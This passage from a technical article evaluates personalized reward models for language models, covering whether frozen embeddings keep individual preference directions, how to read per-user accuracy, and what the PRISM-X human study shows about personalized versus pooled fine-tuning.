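Log-loss could reveal some differences that accuracy misses. If the shared model gives everyone a 75% chance of choosing a response, but one user's true chance is 55%, both figures lead to the same prediction, so learning the lower one would improve log-loss but not accuracy. One could also measure accuracy on pairs that divided other annotators, where the shared direction does little to predict a user's choice. This would make a gain look larger, but it would add little statistical power to a paired comparison, which already ignores pairs on which both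 models agree.

### Do frozen embeddings hide individual differences?

RBD, LoRe and MRM all use embeddings from an existing reward model trained on the pooled choices of many people. If that training removed the features on which people disagree, adding basis rewards could not recover them, and the accuracy curve would be flat for any population.

The objection is plausible because pooled training cancels out opposing tastes, as it did for Ada and Ben. Lee and colleagues note that a shared model then gives nearly equal scores to the responses that users disagree about.

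Two embeddings can be far apart and still get the same score, because the score is the dot product of the embedding and one vector, the reward head. The scores are equal if the difference between the embeddings is perpendicular to that vector. Pooled training doesn't reward the model for keeping a feature that cancels out on average, but it doesn't directly push the model to erase it either.

Measurements by Eldagla and colleagues suggest that at least some such features remain in the embedding. The fluency direction they estimated had a cosine similarity of only −0.04 with the reward head, so it has almost no effect on the pretrained score. Yet estimates of this direction from separate halves of their examples agreed closely, with cosine similarities of 0.97 and 0.94 for the two models that wrote the examples. The embedding therefore contains a stable fluency direction that basis rewards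 could use.

The case is weaker for disagreements about values, which are common in PRISM. The directions for safety and values were almost identical in the embedding. If that reflects how the model represents the two concepts, a linear reward can barely distinguish users who care about safety from users who care about values. But the example texts used to find the directions may have been too similar. The directions depend partly on which model wrote the examples. For repetition, examples from two models gave directions with a cosine similarity of −0.25.

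Neither of RBD's positive controls answers the objection. The PRISM control added the planted signal directly to the embeddings, after the language model had processed the text. The simulated personas' preferences were also sums of directions in the embedding, so the embedding contained everything needed to predict them. A better control would use a separate model or human judges to label the more formal response in each real PRISM pair, then assign choices to two groups of simulated users based on those labels. If RBD failed to recover these preferences, the embeddings would be a likely cause.

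Pooled reward models carry some information about what individuals want. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) had Gemini-3-Flash write one response that followed a user's personal criteria and another that avoided them. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, from a newer version of the family used for RBD, chose the first response in 67% to 72% of cases without any information about the user. Ma and colleagues attribute this to overlap between personal criteria and general preferences. Human raters also found the first response somewhat more helpful overall, which would make it easier to pick. The result provides little evidence about individual directions, because each user contributed only one query and the test uses scores, not embeddings.

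### Evidence for real individual differences

Among models with few basis rewards, MRM provides the main evidence that individual preferences can be learned. On human labels, it beat a shared model by about half a point to just over one point, and its accuracy for new users rose as they supplied more comparisons. Cai and colleagues attribute the small gains of other personalized methods to scarce data rather than a lack of individual preferences. Testing MRM on each user with its common starting weights, and then with another user's adapted weights, would show how much of its lead comes from adapting to the individual.

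Measured accuracy also varies greatly between people. On PRISM, MRM averaged 37.9% for the 10% of seen users it predicted worst, below the 50% expected from guessing. These users may have unusual tastes, but chance alone could produce the same pattern. If every user's true accuracy were 64.8%, MRM's average, and each had ten test pairs, the averages for the worst 10%, 20% and 50% of users would be about 37%, 44% and 53%, close to the reported 38%, 43% and 53%. If each user had more than ten test pairs, chance would explain less of the spread and part of it would be real, although the cause may be that some people are less consistent than others.

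Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested personalization on people in *PRISM-X*, without relying on frozen embeddings. They fine-tuned two versions of Llama 3.1 8B on PRISM, one on the pooled choices and the other with P-DPO, which also learned a ten-token user embedding for each participant. Two years after the original study, 530 participants returned and talked to four models without knowing which was which: the two fine-tuned versions, the original Llama model, and a model with a personalized prompt.

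After seeing one response from each model, participants chose the one from the personalized fine-tuned model in 31.8% of trials and the one from the pooled model in 28.5%. The estimated odds imply that they would choose the personalized model 52.8% of the time if these two were the only options. The difference was borderline significant (p = 0.054 after correction for multiple tests). After longer conversations, participants rated the personalized model 5.8 points and the pooled model 4.3 points above the original Llama model on a 100-point scale. The pooled model therefore achieved about three quarters of the personalized model's improvement without individual embeddings.

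These figures measure how much people like generated text, so they can't be converted into held-out pairwise accuracy. But as in the reward-model results, learning from everyone's choices together helped much more than also learning who made each choice, even when the language model's weights were also trained.

A pooled model may also personalize without being given the user's identity. Kirk and colleagues suggest that participants may have returned to the same topics and style as two years earlier, so the pooled model could have adapted to them through their prompts. RBD's shared direction could adapt in the same way, because its embeddings include the prompt. Suppose people who ask about prayer tend to want warm answers, and people who ask about tax law tend to want dry ones. One shared direction can favor the answers each group prefers if the embedding represents warmth differently in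 the two contexts. The per-user terms would then not improve accuracy, even though people with different tastes were getting different rewards.

The personalized model's small lead in PRISM-X may also not come from individual preferences, because the two models had different training objectives as well as different inputs. P-DPO learns a generic user embedding for people it has no data on. To separate the effect of individual preferences from that of the training method, a study could use the same fine-tuned model to give returning participants responses based on their own embedding, the generic one and another participant's.
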